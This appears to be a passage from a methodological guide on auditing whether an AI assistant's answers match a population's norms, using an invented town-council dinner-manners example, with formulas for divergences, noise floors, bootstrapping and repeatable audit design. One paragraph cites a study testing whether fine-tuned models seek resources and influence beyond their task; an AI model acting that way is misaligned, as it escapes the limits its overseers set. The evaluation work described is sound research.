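The stated percentages had better alignment scores (0.843 to 0.875) than the log-probabilities (0.765 to 0.804). Their top answers were no closer to the public's top answers overall, so the advantage came from the shape of the distribution. On a scale of spread from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (an even split), human answers averaged 0.77, stated percentages 0.83 to 0.87, and log-probabilities 0.17 to 0.51.

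A flat distribution can score well by accident. OLMo 3.1's stated percentages matched the answers from Mongolia more closely than the answers from all but one other country, although the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text. Both the model's percentages and Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly over the options.

The paper proposes mixing the two distributions, with a weight that favours the top answer from the log-probabilities. Across six models and three sets of questions, the mixture had the same top answer as the log-probabilities 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for stated percentages, but its error against human opinion rose from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture may be useful for simulating a survey, but it is unsuitable for an audit because no user receives answers in those proportions.

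An audit of bias needs the answers that the system actually gives. If an assistant correctly states that 60% of residents want guests to take off their shoes, but tells 90% of newcomers to do so, they get the stricter advice. Meister and colleagues conclude that log-probabilities underestimate how well models can represent a group. That is a fair criticism when measuring knowledge, but if a system really does give one answer nearly every time, an audit should record it.

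Stated percentages are worth collecting as a second measurement because they help to explain a bias. Suppose 60% of a town would answer "yes" to a question, and an assistant answers "yes" 90% of the time. If the assistant states that 60% of the town would say "yes", it has the right information but doesn't answer in proportion to it. If it states 90%, it has the wrong information. Stated percentages are the main measurement only when users ask for percentages themselves.

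Log-probabilities can substitute for actual answers only when the system replies with just an option letter. In a 2024 paper cited by *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026), Wang, Ma and colleagues reported that first-token probabilities do not match the answers that chat models write out. An auditor who uses log-probabilities should check them against written answers for a sample of items.

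### Sampling the contexts

The response distribution for an item is an average over contexts,

$$p_i = \sum_c w_c\, p_i(c),$$

where $p_i(c)$ is the share of answer $i$ in context $c$ and $w_c$ is the weight of that context. The auditor has to decide which contexts to include and how much each counts.

The wording of a prompt is the easiest thing to vary. Gan and colleagues' results suggest using many wordings instead of repeating one, so 100 answers about shoes could come from 100 differently worded prompts. Repeating a few prompts exactly shows how much of the variation is random.

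If the prompt lists options, their order needs to vary too. With two options, each should come first half the time. Four options have 24 possible orders, so a few rotations and reversals are a reasonable compromise.

The questions should be in the languages people use with the system, in roughly the same proportions. Someone fluent in each language should check that each translated question means the same as the one the residents answered.

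Personas, such as "answer as a 35-year-old woman from Poland", need more caution because they change what the audit measures. An audit without a persona measures the system's default behaviour, which is what most newcomers get. Adding a persona makes it measure how the system portrays a group, so the reference has to come from that group. Czolgowski and Iyasele matched each of their 63 personas, defined by country, sex, age and education, to survey respondents with the same traits. Portrayals can also be stereotyped. When Meister and colleagues asked models to answer as Democrats, 13% of the answers about books were "very unlikely to read", compared with 33% among real Democrats.

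Realistic tasks resemble a survey least. *PLURAL* (2026) tests a model on 900 open-ended dilemmas, such as whether to give employees equal bonuses or reward merit, and a second model scores each response from 1 to 7. The council could ask the assistant to write a message to dinner guests and check whether the draft mentions shoes.

Some changes of context ought to change the answer. People may be stricter about shoes in a house with a new white carpet, and a system that is also stricter there may be matching them. *Repertoires, Not Scores* proposes dividing the shift in a model's preferences between meaningfully different situations by the shift caused by incidental changes in wording. A high ratio suggests that the model is responding to the situation. An auditor therefore needs a new reference for each new situation but can use the same one for paraphrases.

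### Sentence frames from Wikipedia

An auditor who writes all the prompts may unintentionally favour wordings that produce a certain answer. *Prejudice and Caprice* (2024), the first version of the paper that separated average bias from context variation, avoids this by taking sentence frames from existing text. The method has four steps:

1. Sample 10,000 Wikipedia articles and keep sentences with a gendered word, such as "he" or "grandmother", that refers to the subject or modifies it.
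2. Parse each sentence and extract the words that link the subject to the gendered word. From "Detective Smith said he would leave no stone unturned", only "said" remains.
3. Standardise the tense and merge equivalent forms, so that "says", "said" and "said that" all become "The [X] said that [Y]".
4. Weight each frame by its share of all the frames found.

The researchers then put an occupation in place of [X] and read the probabilities of masculine and feminine words at [Y]. They reduced sentences to bare frames because adjectives and adverbs can hint at a gender. They rejected frames written by crowd workers or language models because such frames might carry their writers' biases into the measurement.

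Wikipedia also has human authors, so the method doesn't remove human bias, but it does stop the auditor from choosing the wordings. Its less plausible assumption is that frames are about as common in Wikipedia as in the situations where people use the models, since few people ask a chat assistant to complete an encyclopedia sentence. The council could apply the same idea to better material by collecting questions newcomers have sent to its help desk, removing personal details and hints about the answer, and weighting each type of question by how often it occurs.

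### How the answer format changes the result

The answer format can change which model looks most biased, even when the questions stay the same. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested three small open models with multiple choice, agreement scales and free text. Each model answered each question ten times per version, and a fourth model sorted the free-text answers into the original options.

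One set of 360 questions came from BBQ, a benchmark of short passages about people, such as a boy and a girl in a maths class. Half of the passages don't give enough information to answer the question, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The score for these passages is the error rate multiplied by the net lean towards the stereotype. It runs from −100 to +100, and 0 means no net bias.

| Model | Multiple choice | Agreement scale | Free text |
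|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +16.4 | +2.8 | +1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +15.7 | +2.5 | +7.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +10.8 | −0.1 | +9.2 |

Mistral was the most biased model in multiple choice and the least biased in free text, where it nearly always answered that it could not tell. The order of the options also affected multiple-choice scores. On questions with labels such as "man" and "woman", Mistral scored +7.4 with one order and +30.7 with another.

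Gemma's score of −0.1 on the agreement scales is misleading. Gemma agreed strongly with the stereotype in 24.4% of its ratings, but equally extreme ratings in the other direction cancelled these out. An auditor who uses rating scales should therefore report the distribution of ratings as well as the mean.

The researchers also used Wasserstein distance to compare the models with the US public on 158 OpinionQA questions about gender. Mistral was closest to the public in multiple choice and furthest on the agreement scales, while the reverse was true of Gemma. All three models were further from the public in free text than in multiple choice. But *Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) found that models aligned better with cultural surveys when their answers were less constrained, so neither format consistently brings models closer to human answers.

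Larger models may be less sensitive to the format, but until someone shows that they are, an audit should use at least two formats. One should copy the format in which the population answered, to make the comparison fair, and the other should resemble actual use. If the direction of the bias differs between the two formats, the report should give both results.

### Scoring open-ended writing

An auditor has to sort free-text answers into categories before counting them. This can be simple for short answers. Jo generated 100 answers to each question from a game show and grouped those with the same meaning, such as "umbrella" and "parasol". For advice about manners, a person or a model other than the audited one can label each reply as "yes", "no" or neither. A hand-labelled sample can then be used to correct the share of replies with each label, as for web text.

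Lee, Yi and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to whole essays in *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. Their method, DOVE, uses about 15,000 essays, articles and blog posts by people in South Korea, Japan, China and the United States, on 824 topics such as the role of money in life. A language model lists the values each text expresses, and an automatic procedure merges overlapping ones into a compact codebook. For example, it merged "filial respect" and "filial piety" into "filial devotion". The models under test then write about the same topics, and DOVE compares how often each value appears in their texts and in the human ones. DOVE's distance measure counts a shift between related values as smaller than one between unrelated values.

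In one pair of texts about a good romantic partner, a Korean author recommends a man who puts his family's happiness first and knows when to stop drinking, while DeepSeek-V3.1's text describes a good partner as someone who listens for feelings and respects autonomy. A multiple-choice question would probably not have revealed this difference.

Lee and colleagues tested whether DOVE's scores for 12 models predict how well those models detect culturally harmful content. The average correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.16 for World Values Survey questions and −0.13 for GlobalOpinionQA. A correlation of 0.32 is still weak, and with only 12 models, a single correlation of that size would not be distinguishable from zero. A model could also be good at detecting harmful content without sharing a population's values.

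DOVE is better for comparing values in general than for auditing particular norms, because its score doesn't indicate the direction of a difference and a value's share of mentions isn't the share of people who hold it.

### Refusals and unusable answers

Some replies will contain no usable answer. The auditor has to count and report them, because leaving them out can create or hide a bias. Suppose the assistant answers the shoes question "yes" 60 times and "no" 10 times, and declines 30 times. "Yes" makes up 86% of the 70 answers, which is 26 points above the residents' 60%. If all the refusals were noes, the difference would be zero, and if they were all yeses, it would be 30 points. The report should give this range next to the main figure. If the residents could answer "don't know", the auditor can instead count those answers and the assistant's refusals as a third answer.

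The auditor needs separate labels for refusals to discuss the subject, replies that the answer depends on the host, and replies that nobody can interpret, because each is evidence of something different. In the free-text BBQ answers, Merzlyakova and colleagues' labelling model put refusals, non-committal replies and the occasional irrelevant one into the same category as correct statements that the passage didn't give enough information. They therefore warn that the lower bias scores for free-text answers may not mean less bias. They also report small cases, such as the 54 of 21,600 multiple-choice replies in which Mistral gave two answers and they counted the first.

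The auditor should write the labelling rules before collecting any answers, and resend a request only after a technical failure. Repeating a refused request until the system answers would measure its behaviour under pressure instead of its usual behaviour. The auditor should also report the number of refusals for each item, so that readers can see when an average is based mostly on easy questions because the system declined the divisive ones.

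Log-probabilities can hide unusable answers too. Dividing by the sum of the options' probabilities always produces a distribution that sums to 1, even if the model was far more likely to write something else. Jo found that the total probability a small Llama model gave to people's answers to the game-show questions was almost always close to zero. An auditor who uses log-probabilities should report the options' total probability for every item.

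## Computing average bias and its uncertainty

Once the auditor has a response distribution and a reference for each item, computing the average bias is simple arithmetic. Estimating how much of it could be due to chance takes more care, because the residents, the prompts and the system's answers are all samples, and often the items are too.

### A four-item audit

Suppose the council asks 400 residents whether a dinner guest may do each of four things. It then asks the assistant each question 200 times, with a different wording each time. All the figures are invented.

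| A guest may… | Residents | Assistant | Signed difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask for a second helping | 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.15 | 0.025 |
| decline a dish | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.15 | 0.039 |
| bring a friend unannounced | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.034 |
| leave straight after the meal | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.15 | 0.042 |

Let $p_i$ be the assistant's share of "yes" on item $i$, $r_i$ the residents' share and $n$ the number of items. The *mean signed difference* averages the differences with their signs, and the *mean absolute difference* averages their sizes:

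$$\frac1n\sum_i (p_i-r_i) = \frac{0.15+0.15-0.15+0.15}{4} = 0.075$$

$$\frac1n\sum_i |p_i-r_i| = 0.15$$

The assistant is 7.5 points more permissive than the residents on average, but it differs from them by 15 points on every item. An auditor should report both figures, because the gap between them shows how much the errors cancel.

The standard error of one difference combines the sampling error of both shares. For the last item it is

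$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{400}+\frac{0.65\times0.35}{200}}\approx 0.042,$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.23. Asking the assistant many more times would lower the standard error to 0.025 at best, since that much comes from the residents.

### Items with more than two answers

For an item with several possible answers, let $p_k$ and $r_k$ be the two shares of answer $k$. The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences:

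$$\mathrm{TV}(p,r)=\frac12\sum_k|p_k-r_k|$$

The total variation distance equals the share of people who would have to change their answer to make the distributions match. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) gives an example from a Pew survey about worry over paying bills. The shares for "a lot", "a little" and "not at all" were (0.34, 0.40, 0.26) among all Americans and (0.12, 0.43, 0.45) among those earning at least $100,000. The distance is 0.22, so 22% of the high earners would have to change their answer. With only two possible answers, the distance is the absolute difference between the two groups' shares for either answer.

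Total variation takes no account of the order of the answers. Suppose residents' ratings on a four-point scale split (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). One system answers (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1) and another (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4). Both have a total variation of 0.3, although the first moved 30% of the answers by one step and the second moved them by three. The *Wasserstein distance*, on which the OpinionQA alignment score is based, also counts the steps. For $K$ ordered answers, with $F_p(k)$ and $F_r(k)$ as the shares at or below answer $k$, it is

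$$W(p,r)=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}|F_p(k)-F_r(k)|.$$

This gives 0.3 for the first system and 0.9 for the second.

Summing $F_r(k)-F_p(k)$ without the absolute value signs gives the system's mean rating minus the residents' mean rating, so the sign shows the direction of the shift. If the absolute value of this sum equals the Wasserstein distance, the whole shift is in one direction. If it is smaller, some answers moved up the scale and others moved down.

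The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, $m_k=(p_k+r_k)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,r)=\frac12\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{m_k}+\frac12\sum_k r_k\log\frac{r_k}{m_k}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the amount of information, in bits, that a single answer gives about whether it came from the system or from a resident. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) prefers it to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite when a system never gives an answer that some people chose. Because the Jensen–Shannon divergence has no direction, the paper adds a signed gap that shows whether the model's answers are more socially desirable than people's.

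Published Jensen–Shannon figures are easy to misread because researchers use several versions. For the last dinner item, the divergence is 0.012 with natural logarithms and 0.017 with base 2. Many researchers report the square root, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.11 or 0.13, respectively. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) uses three of these four versions in different tables and identifies each one. Auditors should also state which version they report.

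| Measure | Keeps direction? | Uses the order of answers? | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean signed difference | Yes | No | Yes-or-no items on which "yes" always leans the same way |
| Mean absolute difference | No | No | The typical size of the error on yes-or-no items |
| Total variation | No | No | Unordered answers |
| Jensen–Shannon | No | No | Unordered answers, when errors on rare ones matter more |
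| Wasserstein | Only without the absolute values | Yes | Rating scales |

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* uses the Wasserstein distance for questions with ordered answers and total variation for the rest. The two measures are compatible because the Wasserstein distance becomes total variation when all different answers are equally far apart.

### How the choice of divergence changes the result

The residents and the assistant differ by 15 points on both second helpings and leaving early. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is more than twice as large for second helpings (0.039 against 0.017 in base 2), because only 20% of residents object to them, and a 15-point error is large relative to 20%. The chi-square divergence goes further in this direction by dividing each squared difference by the reference share:

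$$\chi^2(p,r)=\sum_k\frac{(p_k-r_k)^2}{r_k}$$

If a system gives an answer 12% of the time and residents give it 2% of the time, that answer adds 0.5 to the total. The same ten-point error on an answer that half of the residents give adds only 0.02.

Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, found that this choice affected how close models looked to experts. They asked six models, all now old, to reproduce 20 practitioners' answers to a survey about security alarms, and ran each model ten times. The models looked close to the practitioners by Jensen–Shannon, but most looked far away by chi-square, and the models' ranking changed. Giarimpampa and colleagues explain that the models got the general shape of the distributions right but gave rare answers too often.

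Some of the contrast comes from the score formulas, $1-\mathrm{JS}$ for one divergence and $1/(1+\chi^2)$ for the other, which would give 0.98 and 0.92 for the dinner item about leaving early, where no answer is rare. The change in ranking is therefore more informative than the drop in scores. The reference also has only 20 practitioners, so each person accounts for five percentage points and a single changed answer can double a rare answer's share. Chi-square is infinite if a model gives an answer that no practitioner chose. For a consensus reference with rare answers, total variation is a safer main measure. Chi-square is worth adding only if the reference sample is large and errors on rare answers would do particular harm.

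### Averaging before or after taking the distance

Averaging the dinner items first gives 0.55 for the residents and 0.625 for the assistant, which are 0.075 apart. Averaging the distances on each item gives 0.15. The second figure can never be smaller than the first, because averaging the items first lets opposite errors cancel. The mean signed difference is the same in either order.

To compute average bias, the auditor should average over contexts within each item, take the distance for that item, and only then average over items. Taking the distance for each wording and then averaging mixes average bias with context variation, as total risk does. It also requires many answers per wording. With one answer per wording, each share is either 0 or 1, so on the item about leaving early, its distance from the residents' 0.50 is always 0.50, even if the system matches the residents perfectly.

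Averaging too early can make a system look better than it is. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that models seemed to approximate people's numerical survey answers well when judged only on mean answers, but did worse than a simple baseline when judged on the whole distribution.

### The noise floor

Even if the assistant matched the residents exactly, the two samples would differ by chance, and an absolute difference counts every chance error as positive. For a share $r$, with $n_r$ respondents and $n_p$ answers from the system, the expected absolute difference is approximately

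$$\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\sqrt{r(1-r)\left(\frac1{n_r}+\frac1{n_p}\right)}.$$

For leaving early, the noise floor is $0.798\times0.043\approx0.035$, and the observed 0.15 is more than four times as large. The average floor over the four items is 0.032. The mean signed difference has no floor because chance errors in opposite directions cancel.

For items with more answers, Rennard and Xypolopoulos give the expected total variation between a sample of $n$ people and the population they came from:

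$$\frac12\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}\sum_k\sqrt{r_k(1-r_k)}$$

On a question with four equally popular answers, the floor is about 0.15 for 20 people and 0.07 for 100. Replacing $1/n$ with $1/n_r+1/n_p$ also accounts for the sampling error of the system's answers.

Their study shows how ignoring the noise floor can create a false finding. They asked eight models to predict how Americans with particular combinations of traits had answered Pew surveys. Once the researchers allowed for noise, rare combinations, such as Republican atheists, were no harder to predict than common ones. The raw errors were largest for rare combinations, which seemed to confirm earlier reports that models struggle with people who defy stereotypes. But surveys include few such people, so the estimates of their answers are noisy. For Republican atheists, 0.099 of the 0.277 error was expected noise, and the remaining 0.178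 was below the average for typical groups.

Subtracting the floor, as they did there, is only a rough correction. When the true difference is large, chance errors raise the measured difference about as often as they lower it, so subtracting 0.035 from 0.15 would take off too much. Squared differences allow an almost exact correction, because the expected value of the measured squared difference is the true squared difference plus the squared standard error. On the four dinner items, the average squared difference is 0.0225 and the average squared standard error is 0.0013. Subtracting the second from the first and taking the square root gives 0.146, so noise accounts for very little of the measured gap.

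### Splitting the reference sample

Formulas for the floor assume simple random samples. An auditor can check them by randomly splitting the respondents in half, computing the distance between the halves, and repeating this many times. Since both halves come from the same population, any distance between them is noise, including noise from survey weights and the sampling method.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that the average distance between halves of a group was 0.079 for groups defined by one trait, 0.120 for two traits and 0.147 for three. These distances were within 2% of what their formula predicts. GPT-4o mini's errors for such groups were 0.212, 0.238 and 0.269, respectively.

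The distance between two halves of a sample is twice the floor for the full sample measured against its population, because each half has only half the people and both halves are noisy. The dinner audit instead compares 400 residents with 200 answers, so it needs a different correction. On the last item, two halves of 200 residents would differ by 0.040 on average. Multiplying this by $\sqrt{(1/400+1/200)/(1/200+1/200)}\approx0.87$ gives the audit's floor of 0.035.

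The best attainable score can be poor when each item has few human answers. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), the total variation between two halves of the human labellers was 0.45. Against the human labels, a group of models scored 0.49, GPT-5 alone scored 0.57, and random labels scored 0.75.

### Larger gaps where people are divided

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with people on 2,262 requests for advice. Each request offered two courses of action, one of which showed more of a trait: empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness or impulsiveness. For each request, ten people chose the action they thought was better. Each model answered 20 times in its own words, with an instruction to commit to one action, and another model sorted the replies by the action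 they recommended. The gap was the absolute difference between the share of people and the share of replies that favored the action showing more of the trait.

The gap was largest when people were divided. For many models it was close to 50 points where people split evenly, the largest possible there. With 10 people and 20 replies, chance alone would produce a gap of about 15 points at an even split, so noise can't explain the result.

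The pattern shows that the models' answers hardly varied, not that the models were more often wrong on divisive questions. A model that always gives the majority's answer has a gap of 10 points when 90% of people agree and 50 points when they split evenly. Even where people were evenly divided, more than 91% of a model's replies recommended the same action on average. When the researchers took one reply from each of ten models, agreement never fell below 83%, so switching to another assistant would seldom give a user a different view.

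Errors on questions where people agreed are easier to criticise. Some leading models recommended the opposite of the consensus on 15% to 20% of these questions. For example, 90% of people thought a manager should hide their fear of layoffs from a panicked team, but Claude Sonnet 4 advised admitting it. Taubenfeld and colleagues do not argue that an assistant should vary its advice to match the population.

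Other studies show the same pattern with different distances. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) found that GPT-3.5's Wasserstein distance from people grew as people's answers became more varied. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the votes of nine models with 100 human labels per item. The average total variation distance rose from 0.192 on the items with the least human disagreement to 0.345 on those with the most. Part of that rise is noise, because nine independent votes would differ from an even three-way split by about 0.2 but from a 90% consensus by only about 0.1. An auditor who reports that a system does worse on divisive items should therefore plot the noise floor alongside the gap.

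### Resampling respondents, contexts and items

The uncertainty of the average depends on the four standard errors in the first table and on how the items' errors are correlated. If the errors were independent, the mean signed difference of 0.075 would have a standard error of 0.018. But the same 400 residents answered every question, so a sample with too many easy-going people would raise all four shares together. In the worst case, this would increase the standard error to about 0.027.

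A *bootstrap* handles this by treating the data as a stand-in for the population and drawing new samples from it:

1. Draw 400 residents at random with replacement, keeping all of each resident's answers together, and recompute the weighted shares.
2. For each item, draw prompts with replacement, keeping all the answers to a prompt together.
3. If the conclusion is meant to apply beyond the items on the list, draw items with replacement too.
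4. Recompute the average bias, repeat a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Whether to include the third step depends on the claim. The assistant is clearly more permissive than the residents on these four items taken together. But if the items are meant to represent dinner manners in general, the spread of their differences (+0.15 three times and −0.15 once) gives a standard error of 0.075 and a 95% interval from about −0.16 to +0.31. This interval includes zero, so four items aren't enough to tell whether the assistant is too permissive in general.

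Items on related subjects should stay together when resampled. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. A bootstrap also needs enough groups. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite a usual minimum of about 50. With 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to have a 5% false alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. Rennard and Xypolopoulos had only 15 survey waves to resample, so they also left out one wave at a time, and no main result moved by more than 0.2 percentage points.

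A bootstrap interval for an absolute distance will almost never include zero, because distances can't be negative. The auditor should therefore use the noise floor, not the interval, to test whether the system matches the reference. The interval is still useful for comparing groups. To list the personas that each model portrayed worst, Czolgowski and Iyasele ranked them by the lower end of the interval, which kept small groups with noisy data from filling the list.

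### Why repeated calls are not new evidence

If the auditors had asked about leaving early 200 times in one wording, they would know the assistant's answer to that wording very precisely and almost nothing about other wordings. The *design effect* measures the loss. For $K$ answers per prompt, with a correlation of $\rho$ between answers to the same prompt, it is

$$1+(K-1)\rho.$$

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. With $\rho=0.5$, 200 answers to one prompt are equivalent to about 2 independent answers, 20 answers to each of ten prompts to about 19, and one answer to each of 200 prompts to 200.

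Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured the correlation between repeated judgements of the same answer by having seven open models each judge ten times whether it was correct. On one set of questions, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgements gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Across all their tests, a standard error that ignored the correlation was typically too small by a factor of 2.7. Their task was checking answers against a key, so an audit of norms needs its own estimate of the correlation.

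Miller's formulas show how best to spend a fixed budget. Let $B$ be the variance between prompts, $W$ the variance between answers to the same prompt, and $N$ the total number of answers. With $K$ answers per prompt, the variance of the estimated share is

$$\frac{KB+W}{N},$$

which is smallest when $K=1$. Even a little variety helps. When Gan and colleagues spread 200 answers over four kinds of prompt instead of one, the typical error of a bias score fell from 10.6 points to 6.3, and with nine kinds it fell to 3.8. The only exact repeats worth paying for are the few that the auditor needs to separate $B$ from $W$.

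Lowering the temperature to zero makes repeated answers more alike, but it doesn't improve the estimate. In one of Miller's examples, doing this removes the variance within questions and triples the variance between them.

### Testing many items and comparing systems

Testing 40 items at the 5% level will produce about two "significant" differences even if the system matches the reference on all of them. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with $0.05/m$, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Didenko and colleagues mention that STONIC, a test of values in 35 configurations of open models, uses Holm's correction.

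Holm's method makes real differences harder to detect. On an evenly split item with 400 residents and 200 answers, a single test would detect a difference of 8.5 points, but the first of 40 tests under Holm's method would need 14 points. When the auditor only wants a list of items to investigate further, the Benjamini–Hochberg method is a reasonable alternative. It compares the $k$th smallest p-value with $0.05k/m$, which limits the expected share of false alarms on the list to 5%. The average bias needs no correction if the auditor named it in advance as the main result.

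When two systems answer the same items, the auditor should subtract one system's score from the other's on each item and compute the standard error of those differences. Miller recommends this because two systems' scores on the same items tend to rise and fall together. If the two sets of scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the comparison. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to more than two models. With mean signed differences, the reference shifts both systems' results equally, so sampling error among the residents does not affect the difference in permissiveness between the systems. This is not true of absolute distances, so an auditor who ranks systems by their distance from the residents has to resample the residents as well.

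## Designing an audit that can be repeated

A year after the first audit, the town council wants to know whether the assistant has moved closer to the residents' norms. Comparing the average bias from the two audits won't settle this, because it can change if the assistant answers differently, if the residents change their minds, if the auditors measure differently, or by chance. Auditors can tell these causes apart only if they prepare to do so before the first *audit round* (one complete run of the audit at one date).

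### Separating the system's change from the reference's

For one item, let $p_t$ be the system's share of "yes" in round $t$ and $r_t$ the reference share. The signed difference is $b_t = p_t - r_t$, so the change in bias equals the system's change minus the reference's change:

$$b_2-b_1=(p_2-p_1)-(r_2-r_1)$$

Suppose the assistant approves of guests photographing their food in 70% of its answers in both rounds, while approval among residents rises from 60% to 68%.

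| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Residents | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Bias against the original reference | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Bias against the updated reference | +0.10 | +0.02 |

The bias has fallen by 8 points when measured against the residents' current opinions, although the assistant did not change. An auditor should therefore report every round against both the original reference, which shows whether the system changed, and the updated one, which shows how well it matches people now. A developer who published only the updated figure would get credit for an improvement that came from a change in the residents' opinions.

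The identity also holds for a mean signed difference over several items if the items and weights stay the same, but it doesn't hold for distances. If the assistant went from 0.70 to 0.50 while the residents stayed at 0.60, the absolute difference would be 0.10 both times, despite the 20-point move. Auditors who track a distance should also publish the shares for each item.

### What to fix before the first round

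Smith (2005), in *The Laws of Studying Societal Change*, gives the basic rule for trend surveys: "The way to measure change is not to change the measure." The rule is easy to break by accident. In one of his examples, a country in an international survey lost the last item of a scale when someone copied the list from A4 onto shorter American paper.

The General Social Survey, which has tracked American attitudes since 1972, made a subtler mistake in its item on same-sex marriage. The item originally asked whether couples "should have the right to marry". *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes* (Rosenfeld, 2023) explains that the word "should" was missing from 2006 to 2018, which turned a question about what the law ought to be into one about what it was. When the word returned in 2021, measured approval fell from 67.6% to 64.4%. The survey had also switched from in-person interviews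 to online and telephone ones because of the pandemic, so we can't tell from the data how much of the drop came from the wording.

To avoid such slips, the auditor should fix five things before collecting any answers:

1. the items, their weights and the reference data for each;
2. the prompts exactly as the system will receive them, including the language and the order of the options;
3. the settings, including the access route, temperature and reasoning level;
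4. the parsing rules that turn a reply into an answer, and the exact version of any model that applies them;
5. the analysis plan, which names the main result, the statistical test and the smallest change that would matter.

The auditor then publishes a *hash* of each file, a short code computed from its contents. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, so anyone who later receives the file can check that it is the original. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), which shows the value of exact records, asked language models to decide on investments in invented start-ups in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Its code saved every finished prompt, and the prompt files from the first two rounds were identical byte for byte, so the prompts could not have caused any change between those rounds.

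The settings used in an audit can hide a change in the model or make it look as though the model has changed when it hasn't. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained copies of a small reasoning model on medical advice and then tested whether they would decline resources and influence that their task didn't require. With reasoning on, a copy trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful scored about the same as a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it scored 30 points lower. An auditor who recorded only the model's name might mistake a new default reasoning level for a change in the model's norms.

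A new model may also react differently to the form of an unchanged question. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten models about moral dilemmas, switching between "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" so that the same judgement needed a "yes" in one version and a "no" in the other. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed a course of action 91 points less often when endorsing it meant saying "yes". For Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was 7 or 12 points, depending on the settings, and in the opposite direction. An audit that used one version of each question could therefore report a large change in values when a provider replaced one model with the other. Each round should use both versions in equal numbers. Huang shows that this balancing doesn't expose every such response tendency, so a free-text version of some items is a useful check.

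Parsing rules matter most for replies that break the required format. In Facchini's study, 251 of roughly 248,000 replies did, and a fixed rule recovered all of them. Discarding them would have biased one model's result, because its failures clustered by type of founder and by hour.

An analysis plan stops the auditor from choosing the most striking comparison afterwards. Facchini had a plan dated before the October round but kept it private, and later departed from it in three ways, including a change to the main outcome. The paper reports both the planned and revised analyses, which is the right remedy, but a public plan would have been stronger evidence.

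### What to record during and after each round

For every call, the auditor logs the requested model name, the name the provider returned, the date and time, the settings and the full raw answer. Facchini's 2025 round didn't store the returned names, so the evidence for which models answered that year is the saved code and, for three of the four models, billing records.

The calls should run in random order, spread over several days. In October 2026, Facchini's models judged six business pitches in the same sequence, so differences between the pitches could not be separated from changes during the run. Kaplan found that even an unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between server instances.

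Auditors who keep the raw answers can repeat the scoring later. Smith describes an open-ended question that researchers asked in Detroit in 1955 and again in 1971. The answers seemed to have shifted considerably, but the differences disappeared when the 1971 coders recoded the 1955 answers. An auditor who has to replace the model that sorts free-text replies should likewise have the new model score the old replies.

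After the round, the auditor archives the reference data with the survey weights, version number and release date. The survey year alone is not enough to identify a file, because the data can change between releases. According to the General Social Survey's *Social Change Reports* page, the second release of the 2024 data adjusted some variables to protect respondents' privacy.

### Controls for the four causes

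| Cause of a changed score | Main control | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Immediate replicate | The change is no larger than the difference between two runs made back to back |
| Instrument | Control model | A model that cannot have changed also scores differently |
| Reference | Original reference | Bias changes only against the updated reference |
| System | Anchor and undisclosed items | The system's answers change on both, and the control model's do not |

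An immediate replicate is a second full run of the same audit straight after the first. Kaplan had 40 versions and configurations of the models answer every question twice. On the questions about resources and influence, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance. Facchini instead ran a delayed replicate, repeating the audit after five weeks. A delayed replicate also captures the ordinary fluctuation of a commercial service, but the provider may have changed the model in the meantime. Auditors should run both kinds of replicate if they have the resources.

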